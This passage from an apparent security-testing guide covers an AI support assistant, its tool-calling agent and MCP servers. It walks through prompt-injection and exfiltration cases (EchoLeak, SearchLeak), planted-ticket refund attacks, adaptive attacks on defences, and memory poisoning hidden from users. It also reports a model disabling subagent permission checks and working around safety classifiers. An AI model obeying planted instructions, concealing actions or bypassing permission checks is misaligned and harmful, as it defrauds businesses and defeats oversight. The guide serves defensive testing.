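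Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full repair on Microsoft's servers to May. The researchers who found the flaw published on June 11. Microsoft told Goldman that the attack had affected no customers and that they didn't need to do anything. It also stated in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no known exploitation. Because Microsoft runs the service, outsiders largely have to rely on it for information about exploitation. The record gives two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher partly because the company judged that the attack reached beyond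 the vulnerable component.

The index-level access tests would not have found EchoLeak, because the employee had a right to read every chunk in the prompt. The vulnerability came from putting a stranger's text and private documents in the same prompt. Ravia calls this a "scope violation" and knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft describes labels that keep selected files away from Copilot. These would reduce what such an attack could steal but would not stop it. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text strictly separate from internal documents.

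On the example platform, the equivalent is a manufacturer's product page that appears in the same prompt as shop A's internal policies. The testers can run their 50 staff questions and count how many prompts contain both. If 12 do, the company could search product text and internal policies separately, and give the model only the kind needed to answer the question.

Copilot remained open to this type of attack after Microsoft's repair. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar chain, which Microsoft fixed under CVE-2026-42824. The attacker sent a link to Copilot's search page with instructions in the address, and Copilot followed them as soon as the employee clicked. Copilot's filter made the answer safe only once it was complete, but the browser loaded an image while the text was still arriving. The image request went through Microsoft's Bing, which fetches images from any address.

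The list of approved addresses that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. When testers check a fix for this kind of leak, they should test whether each approved address fetches other pages on request. They should also watch the browser's traffic while an answer is arriving, because the finished page may look harmless.

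## Testing an agent and its tool calls

Testers have four days for the agent and can divide the work by the four layers that OWASP AI Exchange describes.

| Layer | On the example platform | What testers try |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasoning | The model and its prompt | Planted text that changes what the agent sets out to do |
| Tool execution | The host's checks on each tool call | Calls that the worker isn't entitled to make |
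| Infrastructure | Credentials, gateways and logs | Finding a tool's key in a prompt, or acting without leaving a log entry |
| Communication between agents | Nothing yet, because there is only one agent | Forged or altered messages, once there is a second agent |

They begin with tool execution, because these tests give the same result every time and show how much damage a misled model could do.

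### Sending tool calls without the model

On the copy, the testers again replace the model with a small program, which now returns tool calls they have written. A tester logs in as an ordinary worker at shop A and types any question. The program answers with one of these calls, and the host treats it as if it came from the model. Suppose workers may refund up to $100 and only supervisors may refund more.

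| Tool call | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a shop A ticket | The ticket | The ticket |
| Search for a shop B ticket | Refusal | The ticket, including its canary |
| Refund $80 on a shop A order | A refund in the payment provider's test mode | The refund |
| Refund $80 on a shop B order | Refusal | Refusal |
| Refund $400 on a shop A order | Refusal | Refusal |
| Refund $400, with an extra field claiming a supervisor's approval | Refusal | Refusal |

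The developers protected the tool that moves money but forgot to protect the one that only reads data. The last row is worth testing because some applications check for approval in the tool call, which the model writes.

Ticket search needs the missing check, and the host should take the shop number from the worker's login and ignore the one in the call. The host must also start sending the worker's identity with each call so that ticket search can check the number against it.

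The same runs cover part of the infrastructure layer. The testers compare the host's log with the payment provider's, since a refund that appears only in the provider's log means the agent can act without the host recording it. They also search the logged prompts for the tools' keys, because anyone who can get the model to repeat a key in its prompt can obtain that key.

### Why a rule in the prompt isn't access control

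Suppose instead that the $100 limit were only a sentence in the system prompt. The model would receive that sentence along with the text of a stranger's ticket and predict its output from both. It might stay within the limit in 99 runs out of 100, but no program would check the amount against the worker's role before the money moved.

Testers can find such rules without attacking anything, by deleting the sentence from the copy and using an ordinary worker's account to ask for a $400 refund. If the refund goes through, the sentence was the only control. The sentence may still be worth keeping once the host enforces the limit, because it helps the model explain to the worker why a refund isn't possible.

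### Permissions the agent doesn't need

The logs from the 50 harmless tickets show which tools each task used. Summarising tickets needed only ticket search, but the host offered the refund and email tools every time. To test whether the host would run a tool the task doesn't need, the testers use the fixed program, which returns an $80 refund call when a worker asks for a summary. If the host carries out the refund, the agent can do more than the task requires, and the testers can report this without having to fool the model.

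They check the data that each tool returns in the same way. If a summary needs only a ticket's text, ticket search shouldn't also return the customer's address and phone number.

### Injection through each outside input

The testers then put the real model back and plant text in each of the five inputs on their map.

| Input | What the testers plant | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text that a worker pastes in | A customer's letter with an instruction to email the conversation elsewhere | The email arrives in a test mailbox |
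| Ticket | An instruction to refund an order | A refund that no worker requested |
| Product page | An instruction to look up other customers' tickets | A search unrelated to the worker's question |
| Refund result | An error message telling the agent to refund a second order | A second refund |
| Email result | A delivery notice asking for a copy to go to another address | An email to that address |

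The supplier's description of the email tool is also an input, but hostile tool descriptions need separate tests. The product page has to go through the real document intake, as in the retrieval tests.

For each input, the testers vary the wording. *DefenseComposer* (2026) uses several families of injected text with the same goal, including plain statements of the goal, instructions to disregard earlier instructions, and imitation system messages. The requested action should also be close to the agent's current work. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) had an agent mark a contract deadline as read while it was sorting emails, which is harder to notice than an unrelated action.

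The agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), the strongest attack against the model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 55% of cases, and in 36% of all cases it succeeded without leaving the user any sign. A defence that added instructions to the prompt barely changed the success rate, which was 57%, but cut the hidden successes to 21%. Testers who read only the replies would have noticed attacks in about 19% of cases without this defence and 36% with it, and might have concluded that it made the agent less safe. Testers on the example platform should therefore judge each run by the tool logs and the test mailboxes.

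### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A list of known attacks is an easy way to start, but a defence that stops all of them may still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and revised the better ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

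Nine or more attacks in ten succeeded against most of the defences. These are the results for some that target prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks parts of the prompt, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Over 90% |
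| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%.

These figures don't predict what a customer with a web form would achieve. The automated attacker had many attempts and plenty of computing power, and it received the detectors' confidence scores as feedback. Nasr and colleagues argue that security research normally assumes a well-resourced attacker because it aims to learn whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that PIGuard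 is better than PromptGuard.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because hundreds of people had more chances to find a successful attack than one program. Even so, a tester should spend some hours attacking by hand after the automated run, with full knowledge of the platform's defences. If the host screens tickets with a detector, the tester should see its verdict on each attempt and use it to revise the ticket.

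### What recent results say about the models

Dziemian and colleagues report on another competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed this in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools, like the example assistant, were more vulnerable (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%).

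Unlike a stranger writing to a shop, the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't build on the agent's reply.

The results also depend on which attacks the tester uses. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of those collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers published 95 attacks that beat Qwen but no closed model. A tester who ran only this public set against a closed model would expect almost no successes and learn very little.

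Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that attackers in a Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark.

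A company choosing a model should consider these results, but it still needs to run its own test. The example platform has a different prompt, different tools and a public form that accepts any number of tickets. Products can also have weaknesses of their own. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that four of seven AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks that got the agent to hand over personal data. Outside testing is also starting to cover whole products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week bounty for injection attacks on production agents, including the software around the model. The Gray Swan competition, which has continued through 2026, includes scenarios for unintended financial transactions, the closest match to an unrequested refund.

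### Longer conversations

OWASP AI Exchange recommends running single-turn and multi-turn attacks separately, because a model that refuses a request on the first turn may comply by the tenth. The results can differ widely. VentureBeat cites a Promptfoo test of GPT-5.2 in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. The figures are weak evidence about planted tickets on a current model, because GPT-5.2 is now old and jailbreaks come from the user rather than from a ticket.

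On the example platform, a worker might first ask how refunds work, then discuss a difficult customer, then ask for an exception. The testers ask for the exception immediately in 20 conversations and build up to it over ten turns in another 20. If the request succeeds in none of the first group and seven of the second, the report should give both results, because the combined rate of 17.5% would hide the difference between them.

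A stranger can also spread an attack over time, because a customer can reply to the same ticket several times and ticket search will return the whole thread. The testers should split one instruction across three replies that each look harmless, in case the platform screens each message separately.

### Memory

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. The security company Adversa AI lists the subjects as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors, poisoned memory and browser extensions. Poisoned memory is the easiest of these to miss in a test, because the harm comes in a later conversation.

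Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, studied personal agents that read a user's email and keep notes between conversations. Their attack works like this:

1. The attacker sets up a stand-in for the victim's agent and trains a language model to write emails against it. An email scores well if the agent stores a chosen falsehood in its memory and doesn't mention this to the user.
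2. The attacker sends the real victim one email and receives no feedback.
3. The agent reads the email, either because the user asks about new messages or during a scheduled check.
4. The agent adds the falsehood to its memory and gives an ordinary reply, or none.
5. In a new conversation, the user asks a related question, and the agent relies on the false memory.

The researchers built 108 cases with a real mail server, used 52 for training and tested on the other 56. The table gives the percentage of the 56 test cases in which each stage succeeded.

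| Model and situation | Stored | Hidden from the user | Affected later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, scheduled check | 96.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.4, user asks about email | 94.6 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, scheduled check | 73.2 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, user asks about email | 51.8 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.4, user also asks what the agent did | 67.9 | 7.1 | 48.2 | 1.8 |

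In the last row, only one case in 56 achieved all three, but the agent still stored the falsehood in two-thirds of cases, and it affected later behaviour in almost half. Asking the agent to account for its actions made the attack visible, but a user would still have had to notice the entry and delete it. During a scheduled check, no user is present to ask for that account.

Five simpler, handwritten attacks never completed all three stages on either model, so a tester who used only those would have judged both agents safe. The rates for later behaviour are probably higher than they would be for an arbitrary falsehood, because the researchers started with 200 cases and kept only those in which a memory inserted by hand changed what GPT-5.4 did.

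If the example assistant keeps notes for each shop, the testers can plant a ticket that gives a false returns address. After a worker asks for a summary, the testers read the notes directly and check whether the reply mentioned any change to them. The next day, a different worker asks where customers should send returns. The testers then delete the ticket and ask again, because the note may remain. They also ask from shop B to see whether the false address appears there.

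A stored instruction can cause actions as well as wrong answers. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a rule hidden in a document made the agent add the attacker's account to calendar events that the user created later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from Forcepoint in which a false fact resurfaces weeks later in unrelated tasks. Some of the follow-up questions should therefore be unrelated to the original ticket. The safest repair is to save notes only from what workers write themselves. If the company needs notes from tickets, each note should include its source and require a worker's approval.

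### Delegation between agents

Suppose the company adds a second agent that reads tickets and passes summaries to the one with the refund and email tools. The testers plant an instruction in a ticket and check whether it appears in the summary. They also impersonate the second agent and send messages to the first, to see whether it accepts a forged sender or a false claim of supervisor approval.

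Testers should check permissions separately. When an ordinary worker's request passes through two agents, the final tool call should run with that worker's permissions. If it runs with the more powerful agent's permissions, the worker can get an unauthorized $400 refund by asking the less powerful agent to request it.

An agent also shouldn't be able to choose the permissions of an agent it starts. Through monitoring, Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, with no attacker involved, launched subagents with permission checks disabled, apparently to finish the user's task. These cases and those in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Testers can have the fixed program request a subagent without permission checks and confirm that the host refuses.

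### When a tool or the agent fails

Attackers can sometimes cause errors, and ordinary faults can do the same damage. The testers try four:

- The payment provider's stand-in makes a refund but delays its reply until the host gives up. If the agent tries again and the customer receives two refunds, the refund tool needs a unique number for each request so that it can recognise a repeat.
- A very long ticket nearly fills the prompt, and the host drops older text to make room. The refund limit should hold even if the system prompt is among the text it drops.
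- The refund succeeds, but the email confirming it fails. The agent should report exactly that and not start again from the beginning.
- The service that records approvals stops responding. The host should refuse new refunds until it recovers.

The fixed program can produce the tool calls for most of these tests. The second and third tests also need some runs with the real model, because they partly check how it reacts to a cut or incomplete record.

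### Human approval

If a worker must approve each refund, the testers check whether that control can fail. They first check the payment provider's log to see that no refund is issued before approval. They then change the amount after the worker has approved it, which should cancel the approval, and try to approve a request from another worker's account. The approval screen should show the amount and recipient from the tool call, not the model's description of the call, because an attacker who controls the model could use that description to mislead the worker.

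Claude for Chrome, which lets the model act in a user's browser, shows why an agent needs to check the source of a click. Manifold Security found that it would start one of nine built-in tasks after a click without checking whether the click was real, so another extension could forge the click. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the user still had to approve the forged task in the default mode, but a user who had turned on "Act without asking" was not asked. Anthropic had earlier restricted callers to the fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' view that this limited the requests an extension could make without changing who could make them.

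The last thing to test is whether people read what they approve. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether urgency, confusion or fatigue leads people to approve a bad request. Phishing the staff is out of scope, so the company asks volunteers to review 40 requests, telling them that some are wrong but not which. Volunteers who expect errors will probably be more careful than busy staff. If even they approve a refund to the wrong customer, the company shouldn't treat human approval as its main protection.

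### Defences and their limits

Attackers keep finding text that gets past models and detectors, so Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

Limiting privileges is the simplest of these and the easiest to test. It caps the loss, but an attacker can still do anything within the limit, such as obtaining an $80 refund.

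Separating untrusted data takes more work. On the example platform, a model with no tools could read the tickets and return only an order number and a category from a fixed list. A second model, which has the tools, would never receive the customer's words. Workers could still read a full summary if it went straight to their screens. This blocks planted instructions, but a customer's false report of a broken kettle will still end up in the "damaged goods" category, and somebody has to decide whether to believe it. The testers should check every field that passes between the models, because a free-text "reason" field would let planted instructions reach the second model.

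Monitoring can catch attacks that get past other defences, but programs that look for suspicious behaviour may miss a careful one. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentDoG, which reviews an agent's complete run. It missed 93% of their attacks on OpenClaw, the personal agent in the GPT-5.4 tests, and 40% of those on agents built with Anthropic's Claude Code kit. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected, which it considers weak evidence of this.

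An alert based on effects is more dependable. The company could compare each refund with the workers' recorded requests and flag any without a match. The testers cause an unmatched refund and time the response. If the alert takes two hours and the payment provider can cancel refunds for only 30 minutes, the alert will help an investigation but come too late to cancel the refund.

### Worked example: a ticket that asks for a refund

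The testers create a customer of shop A with an $80 order. Posing as that customer, they use the public form to submit a ticket containing an instruction to refund the order. A colleague with an ordinary worker's account asks the assistant to summarise the new tickets and never mentions a refund. The testers do this 40 times, resetting the copy after each run. They then repeat the test with a $400 order.

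| Step | $80 order | $400 order |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket reaches the prompt | 40 | 40 |
| The model writes a refund call | 6 | 5 |
| The host passes the call to the refund tool | 6 | 0 |
| The payment provider's test mode records a refund | 6 | 0 |

The host stopped every $400 refund because the worker's limit is $100, and allowed the $80 refunds because the worker is entitled to make them. Access control worked correctly in all 11 cases, but the customer still received six refunds that nobody had requested. A stricter limit wouldn't solve this, since attackers can keep their orders below it.

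The step at which a run stops indicates what to do next.

| Outcome | What it means | Next step or fix |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket isn't in the prompt | The model never faced the attack | Correct the test |
| The model writes no refund call | The model resisted this time, and no later check ran | Repeat the run, and test the host with the fixed program |
| The host refuses because summaries don't need refunds | The restriction on tools works | Keep it, and test other tasks |
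| The host asks the worker, who declines | Approval worked for this worker | Test it with tired or hurried reviewers |
| The refund goes through with no question to the worker | The host treats the worker's right to refund as a request for one | Change the host |
| A refund exceeds the worker's limit or affects another shop | Access control has failed | Change the host and the refund tool |

The example falls in the fifth row. The company should stop offering the refund tool during summaries. For other tasks, the host should show the worker the order, amount and recipient, and wait for confirmation before sending the call.

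To check the repair, the testers again replace the model with the fixed program, which writes the $80 refund call every time. The host must refuse the call during a summary. If a worker has asked for a refund, the host must wait for that worker to confirm and then let the refund go through. Testing with the real model would be less reliable, because 40 more runs without a refund could be partly luck, particularly if the model writes the call in only 15% of them.

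## Testing an MCP server as a network service

In the agent tests, every tool call went through the MCP host. Over the next two days, the testers bypass the host and send requests straight to the company's MCP server. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training guide from PortSwigger, the maker of the web-testing program Burp Suite, describes such a server as a web API that accepts requests from any client that can send them, not only AI assistants.

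The testers first try to reach the server from outside the copy's network, which should fail. Then they test it from the host's position in the network, because an attacker who has found a flaw in the web application may be able to send requests from there.

Suppose the company has already made the repair recommended after the agent tests. On the copy, the host now sends each request with a token identifying the worker, the shop and the role. Before the repair, the server could only tell whether a request came from the host, so testers would have had no worker identities to test.

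### What a server offers

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which each request names a method and its parameters. A tester needs only a few methods to map a server.

| Method | What the server returns |
|---|---|
| `server/discover` | The protocol versions and features it supports |
| `tools/list` and `tools/call` | The functions it offers, and the result of running one |
| `resources/list` and `resources/read` | Documents or records, each with its own address |
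| `prompts/list` and `prompts/get` | Prepared text for the model, filled in with values from the request |

Resources and prompts need the same access tests as tools. If the company also offered tickets as resources, the new check in ticket search wouldn't protect them, because reading a resource runs different code.

### Listing capabilities and calling hidden tools

The testers request every list with each account, and again without a token. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server show different tools to callers with different credentials, so a supervisor's list may be longer than a worker's. The testers then compare the lists with the source code, because a server can run tools that it doesn't list for any caller.

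Next, testers call every tool by name from every account, including tools missing from that account's list. PortSwigger warns that a server may hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it. A model rarely calls a tool that isn't in its prompt, so ordinary use is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a request that lacks required metadata gets error code -32602, which is also the code for an unknown tool. A tester who forgot the metadata could wrongly record a refusal for every tool on the server. To prevent this, the testers first send each call from an account that should succeed, then change only the token.

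### Omitting and swapping credentials

The testers repeat the web application's token tests using a working ticket search, and add a test with a token from shop B. Some servers accept a worker's token after logout until it expires, so the company has to state how long a token may keep working after logout.

PortSwigger lists authentication that fails open as a separate problem. To test for it, the testers switch off the copy's login server and send a request with an invalid token. If the MCP server can't check a token, it should refuse the request.

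Testers also try changing the client name. Each request can include the name and version of the program sending it, but nothing verifies them, and the specification advises against using them for security decisions. A server fails the test if it gives extra access to a program that sends the name "admin console".

A correct login check doesn't make a server secure. Slides from MCP DevSummit Mumbai, a developers' conference, describe an assessment of live servers in which two handled authentication correctly but still had a critical flaw. Another server, for managing personal contacts, let callers read other accounts' records and offered 38 tools to callers who hadn't logged in.

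### Tokens meant for another service

Many remote MCP servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another service without sharing a password. An authorization server asks the user to approve the access and then issues the program a token.

One login server may issue tokens for several services. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires an MCP server to accept only tokens issued for its own use. To check this, a tester logs in to the company's reporting website as an ordinary worker and sends the token issued for that website to the MCP server. The token is unexpired and belongs to a real worker, so the only reason to reject it is that it was issued for another service. If the MCP server accepts it, someone who steals a token from the reporting website can also use the MCP server to search tickets and issue refunds.

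The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the caller's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that this can bypass rate limits and put the wrong identity in the other service's logs. To check for this, the testers issue a refund and read the log of the stand-in for the payment provider. The request should carry the MCP server's own credential, and the worker's token shouldn't appear anywhere.

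### The confused-deputy flow

An MCP server that logs in to another service for its users can become a confused deputy. Suppose the company lets each shop connect its own payment account through the provider's login page. An attack is possible if four conditions hold: the MCP server uses the same client ID at the provider for everyone, any program can register with the MCP server, the provider remembers earlier approvals in a cookie, and the MCP server doesn't ask users to approve each new program. The test uses two testers:

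1. The first tester logs in as shop A's supervisor, connects the payment account and approves the request on the provider's page. The provider stores a cookie in the browser.
2. The second tester registers a new program with the MCP server, with a return address on a web server that the testers control.
3. The first tester opens a link that starts a login for this new program.
4. The MCP server should now display its own page, naming the program, the access it wants and the return address. If the tester declines, the flow should stop.
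5. If the server skips this page, the provider finds the cookie, doesn't ask for approval either, and sends the browser back to the MCP server. The MCP server then sends a login code to the testers' web server, and the test has failed.

An attacker could exchange the code for a token and act as the supervisor. The testers should also check when the server sets the cookie that tracks the login. If the server sets it before the user approves, a crafted link can skip the approval page even though the page works normally.

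Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes real servers that were missing consent checks, so one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of an account. Obsidian reported the flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September. The current MCP version deprecates the open form of registration used in step 2, but servers that still support it need this test.

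### Testing the arguments

The server has to check tool calls against the tool's schema, which defines the fields and types the tool accepts. The host may also do this, but an attacker can bypass the host by calling the server directly. To test the server's check, the testers send text where the schema requires a number, leave out required fields, add unknown ones and send a very long value. They also repeat the web application's database injection tests on every field that the server uses in a query.

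A path traversal attack uses a file name that includes steps up to a parent folder, so that the server reads a file outside the permitted folder. On an MCP server, testers should try this in resource addresses and in cursors, the markers a client sends back to get the next page of a list. They place a canary file just outside the permitted folder and try to read it, which is safer than requesting a real system file.

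The web application's SSRF test applies to every field that accepts a URL. The login server may need the same test, because in the newer form of registration a program identifies itself by the URL of a document that describes it, and the login server fetches that document.

### What the July 2026 version changed

Before the MCP version dated July 28, 2026, a client began with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session ID that every later request had to include. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) shows a tool call as a single request that any copy of the server can handle. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* confirms that this version removed the handshake and protocol-level sessions.

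This removes some attacks and requires new checks. The last two checks in the table test the host, which testers connect to a stand-in server.

| New or changed feature | What the testers do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Handles passed as arguments, which replace session state | Use shop A's handle with a shop B token | The server returns shop A's data |
| Headers that repeat the method and tool name | Name ticket search in the header and refund in the body | The refund tool runs |
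| Caching labels on lists and resources | Compare the results that different accounts receive | Results differ between accounts but carry the label "public" |
| State that the client returns with extra input | Change an amount in the state, or send it twice | The server makes an altered or second refund |
| A check on which login server issued a code | Have a stand-in login server give the wrong issuer | The host sends the code to any login server |
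| References to outside addresses in tool schemas | Add a reference to a page on the testers' web server | That server's log records a visit |

A handle identifies something the server has stored, such as a shopping cart or a report. According to Model Context Protocol, a handle "is a name, not a capability", so a server with logins should check the caller's rights each time it receives one. Sequential handles, like report 117 and report 118, are easy to guess, but making them random doesn't replace the rights check, as with conversation numbers.

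A request that names one tool in its header and another in its body can get past a gateway that reads only the header. For example, if the gateway blocks refunds at night by checking the tool name in the header, a request with "ticket search" in the header and "refund" in the body would get through. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires the server to reject such a request with HTTP status 400 and error -32020. Earlier protocol versions had no such rule, so the testers repeat the request with an older version number, which the gateway should reject.

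A "public" caching label lets any shared cache give the result to any user, even if the server required a login to produce it. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) warns against relying on the label for access control. If the company offered shop A's internal return policy as a resource and marked it public, a shared cache could give it to shop B without the server receiving shop B's request. Tool call results aren't on the list of cacheable results, so a cache that stores them is also a finding.

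Servers can also pause a tool call to ask the user for input. Suppose the refund tool asks the worker to confirm and returns the order and amount as state, which the host sends back with the answer. Model Context Protocol requires servers to treat this state as attacker-controlled, and to protect it against changes if it affects access or business decisions. The testers change the amount in the state from $80 to $90, which is still within the worker's limit, so the limit check can't be the reason for a refusal.

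The issuer check protects a host that uses several login servers, one of which an attacker may control. Without it, the host could send the attacker a code that an honest login server had issued. Before sending the code anywhere, the host must, under the Model Context Protocol, compare the issuer's name in the response with the one it recorded earlier.

In the new version, the client also can no longer resume a response after the connection breaks and has to send the request again with a new ID. A refund tool that relies on the request ID to recognise a repeat could therefore pay twice. To check for this, the testers rerun the delayed-refund agent test with a broken connection.

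### Tests that older versions still need

Many servers will support both old and new clients for some time. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* explains that the protocol's official Ruby SDK does this by default. To find out which protocol versions the company's server accepts, a tester requests one that doesn't exist. The error should list the supported versions.

If the list includes a version with sessions, the testers start a session as a worker at shop A. They then send its session ID once with a shop B token and once without a token. Neither request should get shop A's data, because the specification forbids using sessions for authentication. They also collect 20 session IDs and look for a pattern. If several machines share a queue of messages, one tester sends an event under another's session ID and checks whether the other tester's client receives it. If it does, an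 attacker could insert text into someone else's conversation.

A server that supports only the new version should ignore session IDs and answer the old GET and DELETE requests with status 405.

An older test, for DNS rebinding, applies to every version. In this attack, a malicious web page makes the browser treat a server on the user's own machine or network as part of the page's site. MCP servers therefore have to check the Origin header, which identifies the site a browser request came from. The testers send a request with an unrelated site in that header and expect status 403.

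### "Exposed by Design"

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested MCP servers on the public internet. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, software registries and internet scanners, and confirmed 640 servers over four runs in July. Padilla then ran automated tests on 414 of them for nine kinds of flaw, excluding denial of service. The tests led to 68 security advisories, 19 of which were public when Padilla wrote.

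Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, and that the 640 servers advertised 687 tools for running operating system commands. Of the servers confirmed on July 21, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Some of the flaws were clearly real. One server, for example, put search text straight into a database command, and its maintainer released a patch.

The 91.8% figure means that 380 of 414 servers had no OAuth, and a server that requires an API key instead still counts toward it. In the one run where Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, the result was 106 of 464, or 22.8%. The discussion nevertheless calls 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers".

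Padilla's selection of servers probably raised the figure too. The tests excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which is how a properly configured OAuth server usually responds to a caller without a token.

The evidence for one SSRF finding is also weaker than it sounds. When Padilla gave a document-processing server the address of the cloud metadata service, the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, the cloud credentials there. But a connection that hangs until it times out would cause the same delay, and a working metadata service normally answers quickly. Padilla read no metadata and describes the baseline both as a harmless request and as a request to an unreachable address. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect,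 and the maintainer did restrict the tool to approved sites, but the delay doesn't establish that credentials were within reach. A request logged by a server that the testers control would have been much better evidence of the fetch.

The findings about command-running tools need similar caution because Padilla identified these tools from their names, descriptions and schemas. A tool called "run_command" may accept only a few safe commands or run them in isolation.

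One person verified all 68 findings, and Padilla hasn't measured how often the automated tests are wrong. So the advisories are more reliable than the larger counts of servers affected by each kind of flaw, such as 38 for command injection. Independent checks of a random sample would show how accurate those counts are.

Padilla notified maintainers about flaws after finding them, but hadn't asked owners before testing. The tests included a database injection against a live server.

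### The authentication study

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live servers through two search engines for security researchers. Of these, 40.55% exposed tools without authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

| | Padilla | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
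| Live servers confirmed | 640 | 7,973 |
| Servers tested in depth | 414 | 119 |
| Main subject of those tests | Tools and protocol handling | OAuth logins |
| Share without OAuth | 91.8% of 414 | 69.55% of 7,973 |
| Share needing no credential | 22.8% of 464, in one run | 40.55% of 7,973 |
| Known false alarms | Not measured | 54 of 379 alerts |

The two studies used different sources and definitions, so neither gives a dependable share for all MCP servers. An open server isn't always dangerous. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection and found that most were test or demonstration systems, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

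The researchers tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in each, confirming 325 flaws in total. The 119 weren't a random sample of the 2,428 OAuth servers, because testing required servers that let a stranger register a program automatically and complete a login. The researchers dropped 316 because of strict company access controls. Better-protected servers were therefore less likely to be tested.

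The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let an anonymous caller register a program with any return address. MCP allowed open registration at the time, and an attacker still has to persuade someone to open a link and approve the request. The danger is greater when the approval page doesn't show the return address, as on 72 servers. On 81 servers, the login server accepted requests without a properly protected one-time secret that stops a thief from using a stolen login code. Testers can quickly check for all three flaws on any MCP server that uses OAuth.

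Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's, but they don't mention asking owners for permission. They reported to vendors the confirmed flaws that had practical impact, although Padilla wrongly says they reported none. Nine of the flaws received public CVE numbers.

### NSA's concerns and the MCP Inspector flaw

In May 2026, NSA raised several concerns that apply to individual servers as much as to the protocol. It wrote about the November 2025 version, so its warnings about sessions now mainly concern servers that still support older clients. Its other concerns remain useful:

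- Many servers have no authentication, and those that do often fail to distinguish between reading, changing and deleting data. Testers should therefore try each kind of action with each account.
- The protocol left the renewal, withdrawal and reuse of tokens largely to developers. The current version requires some renewal tokens to change after each use, but testers still need to check that a withdrawn token stops working.
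- Many servers keep few logs or none. After the access tests, the testers look for their own refused calls in the server's log, which should record the account, tool and time.
- Complex but legitimate requests can exhaust a server. The testers check the limit on tool calls in the same way as the web application's limit on questions.

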